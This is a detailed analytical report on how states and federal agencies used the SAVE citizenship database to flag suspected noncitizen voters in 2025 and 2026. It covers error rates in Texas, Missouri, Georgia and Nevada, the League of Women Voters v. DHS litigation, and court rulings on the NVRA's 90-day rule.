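Texas announced its results in late October 2025, during early voting in state and local elections. SAVE had flagged 2,724 of the state's more than 18 million registered voters as possible noncitizens, while the state's 2019 list was about 35 times as long. The share flagged, about 0.015 percent, was close to the rate in the Bipartisan Policy Center's study.

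Secretary of State Jane Nelson's office sent the names to 177 counties without reviewing them. Her spokeswoman, Alicia Pierce, said the office is not an investigative agency. But it could easily have checked the names with the Texas Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship from anyone who registers to vote while getting a licence and keeps copies. Potter County asked the department and found proof on file for three of its nine flagged voters, and Travis County found it for 11 of its 97.

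The counties handled their lists differently from one another, as Florida's had in 2000. Some waited for instructions, while others immediately wrote to everyone listed. Anderson County's clerk, Dee Wilcher, gave voters "many chances" to reply because she did not want to remove citizens. Denton County's elections administrator, Frank Phillips, followed the state's instructions and removed everyone who missed the deadline, although he feared that some were eligible.

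The first results reveal little about how often SAVE wrongly flags citizens. In Denton, for example, it flagged 84 voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens, including Sofia Minotti, who was born in Argentina and naturalized years ago. Fourteen others had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. Nobody had established the status of the other 58. The share of wrong flags is therefore between 14 percent (12 of 84), if all 58 are noncitizens, and 83 percent (70 of 84), if all 58 are citizens. Among the 26 resolved cases it is 46 percent, but that figure may be too high because voters with proof had more reason to reply.

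The 14 people SAVE correctly flagged in Denton had answered the citizenship question truthfully, and the office had made the mistake. SAVE did catch these errors, though a clerk rereading the forms would have caught them too.

The estimated share of flagged Texas voters who were citizens rose as counties did more checking. In early 2026 The Texas Tribune and ProPublica collected data from 97 counties that had looked for proof in licence records or sent notices, and found that more than 5 percent of the flagged voters there were citizens. By December the statewide share was more than one in five, according to Stella, or at least 545 of the 2,724. The list had not changed, but officials knew more about the people on it, so an early count of proven citizens depends as much on how far the investigation has progressed as on how accurate the tool is.

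In April 2026 Nelson wrote to ask USCIS to tell her office if it could confirm that anyone previously flagged was a citizen. The Texas Tribune and Votebeat, a news site that covers elections, reported in July that she had received no reply. Her letter still praised SAVE as "a critically important data set," and she urged counties to use every available source to confirm citizenship. By then her office had asked the Department of Public Safety to check the whole list, a step it had skipped in October, and the department's records conflicted with some of SAVE's results. Voting-rights groups and several voters had sued in March over the skipped check, and the suit was still pending in July.

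### Missouri and Utah

Missouri submitted only about 6,000 voters, whom officials already had some reason to suspect, rather than its full roll. SAVE flagged more than 1,200 of them in seven of the state's ten most populous counties alone. That is at least one in five of the records submitted, more than a thousand times the rate in the Bipartisan Policy Center's study. A preselected group should contain a higher share of noncitizens than an ordinary roll, which makes each flag more likely to be correct. But it may also contain a much higher share of naturalized citizens, the people SAVE tends to misidentify.

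In November 2025, Missouri officials told county clerks to change the status of flagged voters before checking whether the flags were correct, which left those voters temporarily unable to vote. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, looked up the second name on her list and found that a member of her staff had registered the man at his naturalization ceremony. The election board in St. Louis declined to change anyone's status on its lawyer's advice. In December, about 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the Missouri House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

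The lists then shrank. In January 2026 the state sent out revised versions and told clerks to restore the voters who had dropped off.

| County | First list | Revised list | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County | 691 | 133 | 558 (81%) |
| Boone County | 74 | 33 | 41 (55%) |

In St. Louis County, at least four in five of the original flags were therefore wrong. USCIS had already written to Missouri and four other states in early November to correct some flags, before the counties received their first lists. The state did not explain the January revision. When a Missouri official asked why one voter's result had changed from noncitizen to citizen between two searches, USCIS replied that it had gained access to passport data in the meantime.

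Any assessment of SAVE should account for the date of a flag, since one from October 2025 and one from October 2026 may rest on different records. For the same reason, a state should run flagged voters through SAVE again before writing to them. After the revision, Missouri planned to send letters to those still listed and give them 90 days to respond, three times as long as Texas allows.

Utah took a slower approach, auditing more than 2 million registrations with SAVE's help in April 2026. It reported in May that 27 belonged to noncitizens and another 25 probably did, together about one in 38,000 records. These counts are the audit's conclusions, not SAVE's raw flags, so they don't show SAVE's error rate. Texas's share of suspected noncitizens is much higher, about one in 8,300 voters even after removing the fifth of its list who proved to be citizens. Some of the gap may reflect Texas's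 larger immigrant population, and some must reflect unresolved cases that Texas still counts as possible noncitizens.

Precision measured in one state does not necessarily apply in another. At Utah's rate, a roll of ten million would contain about 260 noncitizens. If SAVE found them all and also flagged 396 citizens, as in the calculation above, only 260 of its 656 flags would be correct. Its precision would be about 40 percent instead of 78, even though it was no more likely to misjudge any individual citizen. A state with fewer noncitizens on its roll should expect a larger share of its flags to be wrong, unless it also has fewer naturalized voters for SAVE to misjudge.

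By early 2026, at least seven states with a combined total of about 35 million registered voters had published results from SAVE checks. SAVE had identified roughly 4,200 people as noncitizens, or 0.012 percent of registered voters in those states. This figure is not adjusted for errors.

### What the USCIS accuracy rate measures

USCIS reports a very different number. In a 2026 filing with Congress, it lowered SAVE's reported accuracy rate from 99 to 98 percent and still called it high. The rate applies only to manual checks, according to The Washington Times. It measures how often USCIS staff are right when they investigate cases in which SAVE's records contradict someone's claim to be a citizen. It excludes the automated replies that produced the lists in Texas and Missouri.

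If all 1,800 flags in the ten-million-voter example went through a manual check that was right 98 percent of the time, about 36 of the results would be wrong. At the Bipartisan Policy Center's rate, 396 of the flagged voters would be citizens. The most likely explanation is that many flags reach county offices without such a check. The two measurements may also cover different groups of people, since SAVE still serves benefit offices too.

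EPIC raised a similar objection to the housing rule. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had relied on a 1 percent figure from SAVE, and EPIC argued that the figure had nothing to do with how well SAVE verifies citizenship. EPIC is a party to the lawsuit over the overhaul, but its objection is sound, because an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which cases it covers.

The drop from 99 to 98 percent does not show that the expansion caused many wrong flags, as Nik Sus, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, suggested. The rate does not cover all 60 million names run through SAVE, so one percentage point does not represent 600,000 people. At 0.018 percent, 60 million names would produce about 10,800 flags, and if each had received a manual check, one percentage point would be about 108 people. Sus has a stronger point in asking why USCIS did not test the system before offering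 it nationwide. By the Bipartisan Policy Center's rates, about 2,400 of those 10,800 people would be citizens.

### League of Women Voters v. DHS

The League of Women Voters, several of its state affiliates and EPIC sued DHS, the Social Security Administration and other federal defendants in 2025, under laws other than the NVRA. They claimed first that the Social Security Act bars the Social Security Administration from disclosing Social Security numbers and related records. Their second claim was under the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts disclosure without consent and requires agencies to give the public notice and a chance to comment when they change a program like SAVE. DHS launched the new SAVE in May 2025, but its formal notice of the change, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, dates from October. The third claim was that the overhaul was "arbitrary and capricious," which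 is grounds for a court to strike down an agency decision under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The accuracy of the data matters mainly to the third claim. The first two could succeed even if SAVE made no mistakes, much as Indiana's law would have violated the NVRA even if every match had been correct.

The government replied that the organizations lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that would entitle them to sue, and that the overhaul broke none of the three laws. It also relied on section 1373 of the federal immigration code, which bars government bodies from restricting the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status with immigration authorities, regardless of other laws. The government argued that Congress had therefore authorized DHS to use Social Security numbers and related records. One difficulty with this argument is that a Social Security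 number identifies a person but does not show whether they are a citizen. The government's best answer is that nobody can look up a person's status without first identifying them.

In November 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied the plaintiffs' request to suspend the overhaul in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2025). After the case was fully argued, she ruled for them on all three claims on June 22, 2026, and set aside the new SAVE and its notices. The Campaign Legal Center's *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion* (2026) describes the agencies as having combined citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable." The group had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

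USCIS paused some of SAVE's features to comply. The ruling left in place the lists that states already had, so Texas continued investigating its 2,724 names. In July a different federal judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana, which had an earlier settlement with the department. For a time, those four states could use the system even though a court had set it aside for everyone else.

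The government appealed and asked Sooknanan to suspend her ruling in the meantime (Department of Homeland Security, *Defendants’ Motion for Stay Pending Appeal*, 2026). A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, addressed an emergency request in its September 4 order, *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The ruling remained in force, and four days later the government turned to the Supreme Court. Travis County, which had received 97 of the flagged names in Texas, was among those that filed briefs there.

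On September 25 the Supreme Court granted the stay, which made all the 2025 features available again until the appeals court rules and the Supreme Court finishes with any further appeal. If the justices decline to hear such an appeal, the stay ends automatically. An applicant for a stay ordinarily has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. The grant therefore suggests that the majority expected the government to win, either on standing or on the law, but it does not settle whether the overhaul was legal.

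Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, dissented, arguing that the majority had ignored real harms to voters (Stella, 2026, *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*). Evidence from Missouri supports them on those harms, since SAVE's errors had led the state to leave citizens temporarily unable to vote. A defender of the stay could answer that Missouri officials chose to act before checking, and that federal law did not make them do so.

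The stay came 39 days before the midterm elections, inside the quiet period. Election experts expected it to have little immediate effect, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

### The defence of SAVE

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, has acknowledged that the system cannot always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He denies that the rollout was reckless or untested. He mainly argues that SAVE confirms citizenship where it can and that the states are responsible for the remaining cases. In those cases, he said, it is "up to you to determine" whether the person stays on the roll.

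This fairly describes what a flag should be, and Texas and Missouri did skip checks they could have made. But USCIS still influences what happens after it replies. The program's terms require a state that cannot get a confirmation to ask the voter for proof. Broderick has also said that his agency refers voters whom SAVE flags as noncitizens to DHS for possible criminal investigation. A citizen with an outdated Social Security entry can therefore come to the attention of investigators before any county has reviewed the case, as happened in Texas in 2019 and in Alabama in 2024.

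State officials who use SAVE make a more modest case for it. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that "no system is 100% accurate" and that his office was working to get it right. When asked whether it was a problem that clerks had blocked voters before anyone verified the flags, he called that a "good point." Days after the overhaul, the Institute for Responsive Government wrote that it could also benefit voters, because accurate data could replace demands that people show documents to register.

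Stephen Richer, a Republican who formerly ran voter registration in Maricopa County, Arizona, defended the Supreme Court's decision on practical grounds. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Richer (2026) argued that the ruling would probably not have a profound impact on election administration and might be a small win for the rolls. SAVE flags only about one or two voters in 10,000, which supports his view of the scale. Most of those flagged have not turned out to be citizens, and the program has found noncitizens whom clerks had registered by mistake.

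Texas's list averaged about 15 names for each county that received any, although the large counties had many more. Lists this short can be checked by hand, which weakens the case for shortcuts. Before mailing any letters, a state could compare the names with its own licence files, run them through SAVE again and read each registration form. SAVE also gives states the federal data that Alabama lacked in 2024.

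## Federal lists of suspected noncitizen voters in 2026

States decide whether to run their rolls through SAVE and what to do with the results. In 2025 and 2026 federal agencies also began matching voter data themselves, mostly for states that had not used SAVE. The Justice Department sued for complete copies of state rolls, and DHS compared public voter files with its own immigration records. By July 2026 the administration was announcing totals of suspected noncitizen voters in states whose election officials had not seen the names.

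### The demand for unredacted rolls

Since September 2025, the Justice Department has sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for voter files that include Social Security digits and driver's licence numbers, which public versions leave out. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) reports that judges had rejected the department's arguments in all 26 final rulings issued by October 16. Four other cases were undecided and one had settled. Eight of the 26 judges were appointed by Trump, four by George W. Bush and 14 by Democratic presidents.

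The first seven suits relied on federal election laws and on Trump's March 2025 executive order. The department argued that it needed the rolls to check whether states were keeping them accurate. Judges replied that these laws give the federal government only limited power to make states keep accurate rolls, and no right to unredacted copies.

The next 19 suits relied on Title III of the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which Congress passed after southern officials had destroyed or withheld records showing that they kept Black voters off the rolls. Title III requires election officers to keep, for 22 months after a federal election, "all records and papers" about registration that come into their possession, and to show them to the Attorney General on demand. The department claimed that this gave it "sweeping power" to obtain the rolls.

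Judges held that Title III covers the documents voters submit and not the lists a state compiles from them, which is a natural reading of papers that "come into" an official's possession. They also pointed out that Title III forbids altering the records it protects, so the department's reading would make it a crime for officials to keep updating the rolls, as other federal laws require.

In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Michigan and became the first appeals court to reject a Justice Department demand for sensitive voter information, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information* (2026). The department sued Georgia in January and lost on September 30, according to Bodinson's *United States of America v. Raffensperger*.

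The losses did not prevent federal matching, because public voter files were still available. In a March letter, Eric Neff, acting chief of the department's Voting Section, described an agreement for his office to send public voter lists to DHS. DHS would then "enrich" them with its own records so they could go through SAVE.

The department also pressured election officials directly. In a July 7 letter, Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, warned Georgia that any official who "knowingly retains noncitizens" on the roll could face prosecution, and asked for a reply within five days. An attached Justice Department memorandum, *The State of Georgia’s Compliance with Federal Law Governing Voter Eligibility* (2026), argued that the quiet period does not cover noncitizens who were never eligible. Because the threat depends on what an official knows, an official who doubts a federal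 list has to guess whether a prosecutor would treat receiving it as knowledge.

### The July announcement

On July 16 Trump announced in a televised speech that DHS had identified about 278,000 noncitizens registered to vote. The figure appears to combine two counts in DHS's *Preventing Alien Voting* (2026): more than 28,000 noncitizens whom 25 states found by running 68 million records through SAVE, and more than 250,000 whom DHS found by reviewing the public voter files of four other states. CREW (2026), a watchdog group that has since requested the records behind these numbers, lists the figure for each state.

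| State | Noncitizens DHS announced in July | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| California | 190,832 | Justice Department asked courts to set aside 20,000 ballots |
| New Jersey | 35,152 | State removed 6,600 noncitizens after finding its own software error |
| Nevada | 15,903 | DHS sent 185 voter numbers |
| Pennsylvania | 14,576 | No list of names by late August |

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was more careful in his letters to the four states, according to NPR's *Trump's claims of 250,000 non-U.S. citizens on voter rolls* (2026). He called the review preliminary and the totals potential. He wrote that 118,003 voters matched a noncitizen in DHS files on name, birth date, address and Social Security number. That is 46 percent of the 256,463 people in the table, so most of the list rested on less than a match on all four.

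Even a match on all four details may be weaker evidence than it seems. Public voter files contain no Social Security numbers, so DHS must have added them from another source, which it has not identified. Election experts suggested to NPR that DHS had bought the numbers from a data broker. A broker can find a voter's number only by searching for details such as name and address, and that search can return another person's number. If that person has an immigration file, the number would match it without confirming that the file belongs to the voter. If the match is correct, the voter may still have naturalized since DHS made the record.

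DHS also drew the political conclusion that states with "alien-first policies" have a disproportionate number of noncitizens on their rolls. Its California figure is about 0.8 percent of the state's 23 million registered voters. *10 States Checked Their Voter Rolls With a DHS Database* (Lucas 2026) gives the DHS figure for Texas as 2,296, or about 0.013 percent of 18 million. California's rate is some 65 times higher, but Texas had submitted its own roll to SAVE, while the California number was an upper limit from matching a public file, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of state policy from the effect of the method.

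### Georgia's pending applicants

Georgia uses SAVE, so DHS could count the results of the state's own searches. The Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026) repeated the federal count of 2,549 noncitizen registrants "on Georgia's rolls" as of June 22. According to *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026), the secretary of state's office replied that most of them had never been on the roll.

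Georgia requires applicants to show evidence of citizenship. When the evidence is missing or suggests the applicant is not a citizen, the office marks the application "pending" and investigates. Robert Sinners, a spokesman for the office, told Lucas that staff had run those pending applications through SAVE to double-check them. Most of the remaining records dated from before the state required proof of citizenship or lawful status for a licence, and the office moved them to pending after SAVE flagged them.

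A status field in the voter database separates registered voters from pending applicants, but SAVE reports only on citizenship. Suppose an office submits eight million registered voters and 3,000 pending applicants, and SAVE correctly identifies 500 of the registered voters and 2,000 of the applicants as noncitizens. Counting all of them would give 2,500 noncitizen registrants, when the correct number is 500. If the office then moves those 500 to pending, a later count of records marked "registered" would find none. The count can therefore be wrong even when SAVE is right, either because it ignores the status field or because it uses the field's value from the wrong date.

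The DHS count included applications that Georgia had held back to double-check, so the more carefully the state screened applications, the more noncitizens it seemed to have on its roll. DHS has a narrower point, since falsely claiming citizenship to register is a felony even if the election office never accepts the application, but it announced that these applicants had registered.

Only about 150 of the people on the federal list had ever voted. In September, Georgia published a broader review that combined SAVE results with a state audit. It identified about 430 voters over the past 30 years who may not be citizens, according to AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper. Georgia has nearly 8.2 million registered voters. Flagged voters may also be citizens. State investigators had looked into a Macon man who was flagged as a possible noncitizen and had voted six times since 2020. He had naturalized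 in September 2020, and his wife told investigators he had sent the county his certificate a month later.

### Nevada's 185 voter numbers

On August 13, DHS officials told Nevada in a video call that the figure of 15,903 suspected noncitizen voters was "the ceiling" and that staff still had to review each voter by hand. The next day they sent the state 185 voter ID numbers of people they were confident were noncitizens, according to NPR's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026).

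News reports described this as a retreat from 16,000 to 185, which USCIS disputes. One of its officials wrote that the agency had not reduced the estimate and still had more than 14,000 names under review, 6,200 of them awaiting a final decision (Mueller 2026, *Trump admin quietly walks back claim of 16K noncitizens voting in Nevada*). The 185 are therefore the first results of an unfinished review, and dividing them by 15,903 does not give the precision of the original list. The officials did drop their July claim that the noncitizens had already been found.

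Nevada asked for the names, birth dates and addresses behind the 185 numbers. DHS refused, saying that it had used only the state's public voter list and that the state could look the people up. But Nevada had recently replaced its counties' separate systems with a statewide one, and a voter in Clark County could have the same number as a voter in Elko County, so a number alone did not always identify one person. Sending the names would have revealed nothing to the state, because they were already in the public list.

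State officials checked the registration records they could find, including the type of identification each applicant had used. On September 23 a deputy attorney general, Greg Ott, wrote to DHS that "our records indicate that they were citizens." Neugeboren (2026), in *185 noncitizen voters flagged by Trump admin in Nevada are likely citizens*, reported that Secretary of State Cisco Aguilar acknowledged the two sides might be looking at different people. A registration record without signs of noncitizenship is also weaker evidence than a passport or a naturalization certificate. The state's finding casts doubt on the 185 flags but does not establish that all of them were false positives.

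### The "Unlawful Voter Initiative"

An anonymous federal whistleblower described the manual review in a disclosure dated September 8. Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Alex Padilla published it on September 14 with screenshots and transcripts of staff training. The disclosure alleges that USCIS told officers in its fraud directorate on August 21 to drop their other work for an "Unlawful Voter Initiative." The officers watched a training video of about an hour and 45 minutes and began reviewing suspects on August 25. Each officer had a quota of 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes per person, according to a letter released by Senator Padilla's office (2026).

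At twelve minutes per name, one officer would need 350 working days to check the 14,000 unresolved names in Nevada, and more than 6,400 to check the four-state list. The size of the list explains why the checks are so quick. Twelve minutes may be enough when a naturalization record appears at once. It is much less likely to be enough when the government has issued someone several immigration numbers, because an old residence record can be filed under one number and the naturalization under another. The training material acknowledged this problem and warned that "there will be U.S. citizens in this population."

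The origin of the data is unclear. A trainer described it as compiled with "supplemental magic," and the material on California names only DHS as the source of that state's voter file. Officers allegedly had to accept the registration and voting dates they were given even when they had reason to doubt them. As in Texas, the outcome depends on whether a person naturalized before registering, so a wrong year in the file can make a lawful voter appear to have committed a crime.

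Officers who concluded that someone had voted unlawfully were to create a record in TECS, a law-enforcement database that border officers use. The senators warned that the record could lead to questioning at an airport or a criminal investigation, and that the person would not know the record existed. The whistleblower also alleges that officers had to pose as the voters to search state voter-lookup websites, which may break the law in states such as Virginia.

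DHS did not immediately respond to the disclosure, according to ABC News' *Voter probe may break state laws, wrongly implicate citizens, whistleblower alleges* (2026). Earlier that month, responding to a lawsuit over its use of databases, the department had said it was "laser focused on prosecuting and removing aliens who vote," which does not address the quotas or the data. USCIS's lawyers did address the website searches, describing them in guidance to staff as open-source research for investigative purposes.

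### Testing a list that outsiders cannot see

The usual way to check such a list is to draw a random sample, establish each person's citizenship from documents and count the mistakes. Nobody outside the government can draw a sample from the four-state list. Neither the states nor DHS can easily do the whole check alone, because the states hold the registration forms and DHS holds the list and the immigration files. DHS may have good privacy reasons for not publishing names, but it could publish its matching rules and the error rate in a sample without identifying anyone.

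Trump also cited a preliminary Census Bureau analysis of 128 million voters, which found with "high confidence" that 24,000 noncitizens, or about one voter in 5,300, had cast ballots in 2020. As with SAVE, even a tiny error rate would matter, because wrongly labelling one citizen in 5,000 would produce about 25,600 false flags, more than the 24,000 noncitizens reported. Justin Levitt, a law professor who advised the Biden administration, told Spotlight PA (2026) that a federal report on noncitizen voting lacked the details about error rates that such reports usually include.

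The government has a reasonable case for central matching. Only federal agencies hold complete naturalization records, and states led by both parties have let noncitizens onto their rolls by mistake, as New Jersey's error shows. An initial investigation there found that about 400 of the 6,600 had voted. Louisiana used SAVE to find 403 noncitizens, 83 of whom had voted, and removed them from its rolls. The government can also argue that states cause some of the errors they complain about by withholding identifiers that would make its matches more reliable.

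Better identifiers would reduce the number of voters wrongly matched to other people's records, but they would not correct outdated citizenship records. States can also get most of the benefit by submitting their own rolls to SAVE, as Louisiana did. The state then has the names, and officials with access to the registration forms see each flag before anyone announces a total.

### Removals and prosecutions before the midterms

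Five weeks before the midterm elections, News From The States reported that the federal campaign had not led to enough removals to affect them. Aguilar said that Nevada had not removed anyone specifically as a noncitizen, contradicting a social media post in which Dhillon credited the state with doing so.

The Justice Department asked for an order making California set aside the mail ballots of 20,000 people it considered likely noncitizens, without removing them from the rolls. That is about a tenth of the July figure for the state, though the two numbers may not come from the same list. A federal appeals court declined to step in, according to ABC News' *Appeals court declines to step in on Trump administration's California voting case* (2026), and refused again on October 30. *Appeals court again rejects DOJ’s bid to block some California ballots* (Hutzler, 2026) reported that the majority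 declined "to contravene the Elections Clause," the constitutional provision that leaves the running of elections largely to the states.

On November 2, the day before the election, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 63 people. It said it had charged 195 noncitizens in 25 states over the previous nine weeks, and 239 people with offences related to voting fraud since Trump returned to office. These are accusations, and Rahman (2026) reports in *US takes mass action on election related crimes ahead of midterms* that most of the 63 defendants were lawful permanent residents. He also notes that the Heritage Foundation's database records only 24 cases of noncitizen voting from 2003 to 2023. A determined search evidently finds more cases than earlier enforcement did, but still very few compared with the 256,463 people on the four-state list.

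Some of the cases rely little on bulk matching. Most of the immigrants charged in California during one week in October were citizenship applicants accused of lying on forms or in interviews, according to PBS News' *Immigrants seeking U.S. citizenship targeted in Trump administration's illegal voting crackdown* (2026). Applicants identify themselves to USCIS and tell it whether they have ever registered or voted, so an investigator can compare that answer with the applicant's voting record without guessing which of several people with the same name is on the roll.

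## The 90-day rule in court: Florida, Virginia and Arizona

DHS sent Nevada its 185 voter numbers 81 days before the 2026 midterms, after the quiet period had begun. Whether a state may remove people because of such a list depends on two disputes about the 90-day rule. The first is whether the rule covers any bulk search for ineligible people on the roll, or only searches for people who registered properly and later lost their eligibility, which would leave out noncitizens. The second is whether a removal is still "systematic," and so covered by the rule, when software picks the names but an official looks into each voter before cancelling anything. Appeals courts ruled on both disputes in cases from Florida and Virginia, and in December 2026 the Supreme Court heard argument in an Arizona case on whether the rule covers noncitizens.

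### Florida in 2012

Florida's secretary of state, Kenneth Detzner, looked for noncitizens on the roll twice in 2012. The first search used driver's licence records and produced the list of 180,000 names that Judge Biery later compared with Texas's. Midpage's *Karla Vanessa Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014) names two U.S. citizens flagged by that search, Karla Arcia and Melande Antoine. Detzner then planned to check the roll again, using SAVE, within 90 days of the November election. Arcia, Antoine and three organizations sued. A federal district court ruled for Detzner, but the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed in April 2014.

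In the majority opinion, Circuit Judge Martin (2014) began with the statute's text. The rule covers "any program" to remove ineligible voters systematically, and noncitizenship is not among the grounds on which Congress allowed removals to continue during the 90 days. She thought the rule's purpose also supported applying it to removals of noncitizens, because a citizen wrongly removed in the spring has months to correct the mistake, while one removed in October may not have time before the election.

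Florida's best objection relied on another clause of Section 8, which bars a state from removing a "registrant" at any time except for a few listed reasons. Those reasons don't include noncitizenship either. Florida argued that if the 90-day rule protected noncitizens, this permanent ban would too, and no state could ever remove a noncitizen. Martin replied that the permanent ban was not before the court and that a problem with it did not justify rewriting the 90-day rule.

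Martin held that Florida's searches were systematic because Detzner had used "a mass computerized data-matching process" and then mailed notices, according to FindLaw's *Statute Says*. She also cited the first word of SAVE's full name, "Systematic," as support. That is a weak reason, since the name predates any use of SAVE on voter rolls, but her conclusion does not depend on it. She ended the opinion by saying that states may still remove noncitizens "on the basis of individualized information, even within the 90-day window," as quoted in Election Law Blog's *Arcia v. Fl. Sec of State majority opinion concludes*. She considered such removals safer because they usually follow correspondence with the voter or a rigorous inquiry into one person's case.

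Judge Richard Suhrheinrich, visiting from the Sixth Circuit, dissented. He would have upheld the district court's ruling that the 90-day rule does not apply to noncitizens.

*Arcia* binds federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Judge Manasco had to follow it when she stopped Alabama's program in 2024. The Justice Department's July 2026 memorandum to Georgia contradicts the ruling.

### Virginia's daily removals

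On August 7, 2024, exactly 90 days before the presidential election, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed Executive Order 35. It directed the state's elections commissioner, Susan Beals, to certify that her department was updating the voter roll every day, including by removing people who could not verify their citizenship to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The motor vehicle department already reported customers who had indicated on a form that they were not citizens, but under the order it sent the file daily instead of monthly.

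The elections department compared each file with the voter roll and passed the matches to local registrars. Registrars checked that the two records described the same person, then mailed the voter a notice. Voters who did not affirm their citizenship within 14 days lost their registration. A wrongly ticked box at a licence office could therefore put a citizen on the list, as a similar mistake did in Alabama.

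Virginia removed about 1,600 people this way before a court intervened. The plaintiffs and journalists found citizens among them, including people who had made a mistake on the form. Nobody established how many citizens were removed, so the list's error rate is unknown.

The Justice Department, then under President Biden, and several immigrant and voting-rights groups sued. On October 25 Judge Patricia Giles barred further systematic removals and ordered Virginia to restore the voters it had removed since August 7. Two days later the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, left nearly all of her order in place. Virginia had argued that its process was individualized because each person had given the state the information and received a letter. The judges replied that the state removed people because their names appeared on a list produced by electronic comparison,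 without investigating any particular person. They also rejected the argument about never-eligible voters, for much the same reason as Martin had.

On October 30, six days before the election, the Supreme Court suspended the injunction, with Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson dissenting. The majority gave no reasons. It may have accepted Virginia's reading of the statute, or it may have thought late October was too close to the election for a federal judge to change a state's procedures, a concern the Court has often raised in election cases. The removed voters stayed off the roll, but those who learned of their removal in time could still register in person and cast a provisional ballot through Election Day.

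The stay has since had more influence than an unexplained order usually would. The Justice Department dropped its Virginia suit early in 2025, under the Trump administration. In August 2026 it told the Supreme Court that it had reached "the opposite conclusion" about the 90-day rule, citing the change of administration and the Virginia stay as background. The stay also appears in the question the justices agreed to decide in the Arizona case, *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota* (2026).

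### Arizona's monthly checks

Arizona voters who registered by swearing that they were citizens, without supplying a document that proved it, may vote only for federal offices. The state had 19,439 active "federal-only" voters in July 2023, less than half a percent of its roll, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Mi Familia Vota v. Fontes*, published on FindLaw. They made up 0.76 percent of minority voters and 0.35 percent of white voters, so a check aimed at this group reaches minority voters at about twice the rate of white voters.

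Arizona's H.B. 2243, a 2022 law, requires county officials to check voters registered without proof of citizenship through SAVE every month, as far as practicable, along with anyone else they have "reason to believe" is not a citizen. Officials must also consult other databases, including state licence records and Social Security data, and the checks continue in the period before an election. Officials notify any voter they identify as a noncitizen and cancel the registration unless the voter supplies proof of citizenship within 35 days.

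Mi Familia Vota, a Latino voting-rights group, and many other plaintiffs challenged the law, and a federal district court blocked the cancellations during the quiet period. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers Arizona, affirmed that ruling over a dissent by Judge Patrick Bumatay. The majority relied on the words "any program" and on Congress's judgment that mistaken removals are too dangerous shortly before an election. As an example, it said SAVE may not immediately show the new status of someone who naturalizes just before a weekend or a federal holiday.

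The majority also stressed that the legislature had not shown that any noncitizens were registered in Arizona. That weakens the policy case for the law, but it has little bearing on what "ineligible voters" means in a federal statute.

The United States was originally one of the plaintiffs but withdrew its claims in April 2025, according to Democracy Docket. It now supports the Republican National Committee, which brought the appeal. The appeal also concerns a separate Arizona law that requires proof of citizenship on the state's own registration form.

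### Does the rule cover people who were never eligible?

In the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Respondent in Support of Petitioner* (2026), government lawyers build their case from section 8's vocabulary. The section uses different words for people at different stages:

1. A person who asks to register is an "applicant," and the state must register every eligible applicant who submits a valid form.
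2. A successful applicant becomes a "registrant" and goes on the "official list of eligible voters."
3. The state may remove a registrant only for the listed reasons, all of which concern requests or later changes such as a death or a move.
4. An "ineligible voter," in the 90-day rule, is therefore a proper registrant who has since become ineligible.

A noncitizen does not get past the first stage, so neither the permanent ban nor the 90-day rule applies. The lawyers concede that "ineligible voter" could describe a noncitizen on its own, but they argue that the context excludes that meaning. They compare the phrase to a university policy that bars "any person ineligible to play" from the team bus, which nobody would apply to the coaches.

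The third step of the department's argument is the hardest for the other side to answer. If "registrant" includes anyone whose name is on the roll, the permanent ban has no exception for noncitizens, and Congress cannot have meant to keep them on the roll forever. According to the department, the Democratic National Committee accepts that the ban protects only proper registrants. The department sees no reason to read the 90-day rule more broadly, since it concerns removals from the same official list. It adds that Congress allows bulk removal of felons and dead people during the 90 days, and that it would be odd to give more protection to people who never belonged on the list. The Sixth Circuit had already held in *Bell v. Marinko* (2004) that the permanent ban does not protect people who registered improperly.

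The exceptions for requests, deaths, convictions and mental incapacity leave a change of residence as the only other listed ground for removal. The challengers' best textual reply is that Congress could have limited the rule to people who move, but wrote "ineligible voters" instead. The department answers that Congress added the exceptions to what had been an absolute ban in earlier bills, and that broad wording would automatically cover any new grounds for removal. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that Congress meant to leave out noncitizens.

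The two clauses can also sensibly be read differently. A permanent ban on removing noncitizens would be absurd, which is a good reason to read an exception into it, but a 90-day pause is not, since the state can run its search beforehand and act on individual evidence during the pause. Primary and general elections each have their own pause, so when they fall at least three months apart, bulk removals stop for 180 of the roughly 730 days in a two-year cycle. That is a real burden on list maintenance, but it leaves about three-quarters of the cycle open for bulk removals.

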